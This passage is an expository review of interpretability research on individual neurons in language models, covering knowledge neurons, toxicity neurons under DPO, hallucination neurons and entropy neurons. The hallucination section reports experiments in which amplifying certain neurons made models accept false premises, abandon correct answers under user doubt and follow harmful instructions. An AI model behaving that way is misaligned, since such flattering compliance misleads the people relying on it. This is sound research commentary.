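Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a few MLP neurons express each fact a model has learned. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used the averaged gradient described earlier to estimate how much each neuron raised the probability of the correct answer. To exclude neurons that responded to the wording, they used several phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them.

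"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" examined 27,738 facts and attributed each to an average of 4.13 of the model's 36,864 neurons. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for their high activations changed the probability by less than 2%.

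Changing the output vectors of about four neurons to rewrite a fact made the model give the new answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons. In another experiment, erasing the 20 neurons most often involved in facts about birthplaces raised perplexity on those facts by 107%, but by only 1% on other types of fact.

This is better evidence than the cat neuron had, since it includes interventions and a check on unrelated facts, but two of the numbers are less impressive than they sound. Dai and colleagues adjusted their cutoff until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five, so the small number is partly a result of how they set the search. A 29% fall in probability also doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, the fall leaves it at about 0.43, which may well still be the highest.

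In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar rather than facts. They used pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", where the model has to choose the determiner that agrees with the noun. The search found one BERT neuron for the singular and another for the plural. It identified the plural neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and the singular one for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% with "that". By the measures used for facts, grammar was about as localised, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

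Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural determiners less likely, including some, such as "both" and "several", that weren't used to find the neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

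The suppression seldom changed which determiner the model preferred. The model's accuracy on the pairs fell from 100% to 94.8% in the most affected set, and by 2 to 3 points in the others. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite other researchers' tests, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. Those tests used larger models than BERT, and the success rate depended heavily on the model and the set of facts.

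Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Part of their evidence comes from ROME, a different editing method that changes an MLP's weights and nearly always gets the model to produce the new answer. After they used it to change the model's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". They argue that a system with knowledge would connect the two statements. This argument depends on a demanding definition of knowledge, which someone who only wants to know where the model stores the association between "Canada" and "Ottawa" needn't accept.

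The low rate of changed answers is a stronger objection because it doesn't depend on what "knowledge" means, but it could also occur if backup components take over when the neurons are removed. The plural neuron is a fairly good example of a neuron with a consistent role, so the critique weakens the case for single neurons less than its title suggests.

Only part of the original claim holds up. A few neurons can shift the probability of one fact much more than that of others, but they don't contain the fact by themselves. Consistent with this, one usually has to change many neurons in current models to make them get a fact wrong. Counting changed answers as well as changes in probability would have shown this from the start. Running the search on grammar would have shown that it finds small groups of neurons for more than just facts.

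### Toxicity neurons and preference training

Companies train models to avoid insults and other unwanted output by showing them which of two responses people prefer. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic.

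They began by training a probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's last layer, which it did with 94% accuracy. Then they looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights. Neuron 770 in layer 19 was one of them, and its output vector promotes swear words. They tested such vectors by subtracting them from the residual stream on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text:

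| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract neuron 770's output vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Train with DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

After DPO, the toxic output vectors and all the other weights were almost unchanged, but the neurons were less active on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had left the model's capacity for toxic language in place and had reduced the activation of these neurons through many small changes across its layers.

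In the table, subtracting neuron 770's vector achieved 60% of the reduction that DPO did (0.148 out of 0.245). But this is steering with a chosen multiple of the vector, so the large effect is weak evidence of how much the neuron normally contributes. The drop in the neuron's activation after DPO is only a correlation, since training changed the activations of other neurons too.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang and colleagues tested the claim that DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons. They took the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe, and also a smaller set with clear meanings. In each original model, they replaced these neurons' activations with the ones the same neurons had after DPO, and let the rest of the model respond to the change. The patch achieved between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model,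 which suggests that quieting these neurons is not the main way DPO works.

Yang and colleagues call the earlier explanation incomplete, which is about right. By their count, the toxic neurons make up less than 0.05% of all MLP neurons, so even with a 2.5% share, the average toxic neuron contributes at least 50 times as much as the average MLP neuron. These neurons matter to toxicity, but they don't account for most of what the training changed.

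A useful check would be the reverse experiment, which restores the toxic neurons' original activations in the trained model and measures how much toxicity returns. If later layers partly compensate for the first patch, the two experiments will give different estimates of the share of the behaviour change that goes through these neurons. Either experiment would have revealed the problem in the original claim, because both measure that share.

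### Hallucination neurons

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, and that these neurons also make it comply too readily with users.

The researchers asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the length of its contribution as a fraction of the length of the MLP's whole output, averaged over the words of the answer. They then trained a classifier on these measurements, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights that drove nearly all of them to zero. The neurons left with positive weights were the H-neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, they made up about 0.002% of all neurons, or roughly nine.

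On new trivia questions, classifiers built from H-neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time in six models, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built from the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron classifiers also did better on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, they did better in five of the six models, but in Llama-3.1-8B they scored 43.1% and the random-neuron classifiers scored 50.6%.

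Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. With larger factors, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, trust a misleading text, give up a correct answer when the user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. However, the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, gave in to users more often at first, then less often as the factor increased further.

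#### Many sets of neurons would do

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B, using stricter labels and three sets of questions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on trivia with nine neurons, 0.974 on biomedical questions with eight, and 0.628 on questions from web searches with four. The finding that a few neurons can predict wrong answers therefore held up, but how well they did so depended on the questions.

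The choice of neurons was much less stable. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared, on average, between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. For example, two sets of nine neurons with six in common have an overlap of 50%. Selections made with a different penalty, on squared weights, matched the original ones on at most a quarter of the neurons. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

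The selections are probably unstable because neurons come in correlated groups, and a penalty on absolute weights tends to keep one member of a group and drop the rest. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out. The unstable selections are better evidence than this figure, which needs a comparison with randomly chosen neurons because many neurons may have such a partner among 348,160 candidates.

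Cavus and colleagues also set the nine trivia H-neurons to zero. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop that they count as support for a causal role. But zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop wasn't specific to the H-neurons. The remaining 1-point gap is five questions out of 500, and the significance test compared zeroing the H-neurons with no intervention, not with zeroing random neurons.

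The direction of the effect is odd too, because switching the neurons off should have raised accuracy if they caused false answers. When Cavus and colleagues switched them off in MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%, and when they doubled them, it fell to 46.7%. This isn't a fair test of the original claim, because they included neurons with negative weights, which predict correct answers. Neither follow-up repeated the experiments on compliance, which are the most interesting part of the original work.

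#### Does the signal carry over to other subjects?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models and tested each classifier on the other five kinds. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains.

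The choice of tasks weakens this conclusion. One task was to judge whether financial news was positive, and another was to find security flaws in code. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, but a model that calls a neutral sentence positive has misjudged it rather than invented a fact. If the model is wrong more often with one label than with another, a classifier might also succeed on such tasks by detecting which label the model chose, which wouldn't help it on a different task.

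Transfer worked better between sets of factual questions. In tests by Cavus and colleagues, classifiers averaged an AUROC of about 0.83 on the question set they were trained on and 0.73 on a different one, and every transfer scored above the chance level of 0.5. The trivia classifier reached 0.868 on biomedical questions. The two follow-ups are consistent if the neurons track something about answering factual questions, such as the model's uncertainty, rather than errors in general.

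One can still say that small sets of neurons predict wrong answers to factual questions, and that many different sets would do so about equally well. Repeating the selection on resampled data takes little compute and would have shown that the selected neurons weren't unique. The causal claim still needs a comparison with neurons of similar size and activity, tested on the same compliance questions.

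### Claims that have held up better

The descriptions of some neurons have largely held up under closer examination. Curve detectors are the best-documented case in image models. In language models, the best examples have less recognisable functions than storing facts or expressing sentiment.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines "entropy neurons", which adjust a model's confidence without favouring any particular word. Their weights are unusually large, so their output lengthens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then shrinks all the logits together. These neurons seem at first to do nothing because their output vectors point in directions that hardly affect the logits directly.

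Suppose the best word has a logit of 4 and its only rival has a logit of 0, so the model gives the best word a probability of 98%. If an entropy neuron adds a vector at right angles to the rest of the stream and 1.73 times as long, the stream's length doubles and the logits fall to 2 and 0. The best word still ranks first, but its probability falls to 88%.

If the neurons work through the normalisation, ablating them should change the output much less when the researcher holds the normalisation's divisor at its original value. Stolfo and colleagues compared ablation with and without the divisor held fixed, and found that the neurons had most of their effect through the normalisation. They found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also described neurons that push the model's predictions towards or away from each word's overall frequency.

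There is a different kind of evidence for the universal neurons that recur across GPT-2 seeds, because Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found these neurons first and interpreted them afterwards, instead of starting with a concept and searching for a neuron that matched it. They could sort most of the neurons into a few families. Some of the recurring roles they identified from the weights involved turning off attention heads or changing the model's confidence. They also found the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues examined.

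The claims about entropy neurons and universal neurons have evidence that most of the famous claims lacked. Researchers could read the entropy neurons' mechanism from the weights and then test it by blocking one route to the output. Radford and colleagues showed that their sentiment neuron could change the sentiment of a review, but not by what route, or whether the model normally relied on it. Researchers found the universal neurons by comparing training runs. The sentiment neuron passed a similar test only when other people retrained the model, and the knowledge neurons came from a single trained BERT.

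The claims are also more modest. Gurnee and colleagues said that only a small share of neurons recur. Stolfo and colleagues described a group of neurons that influence confidence. Their account doesn't require any one of these neurons to be indispensable, and it will still be correct if another part of the model also turns out to regulate confidence.
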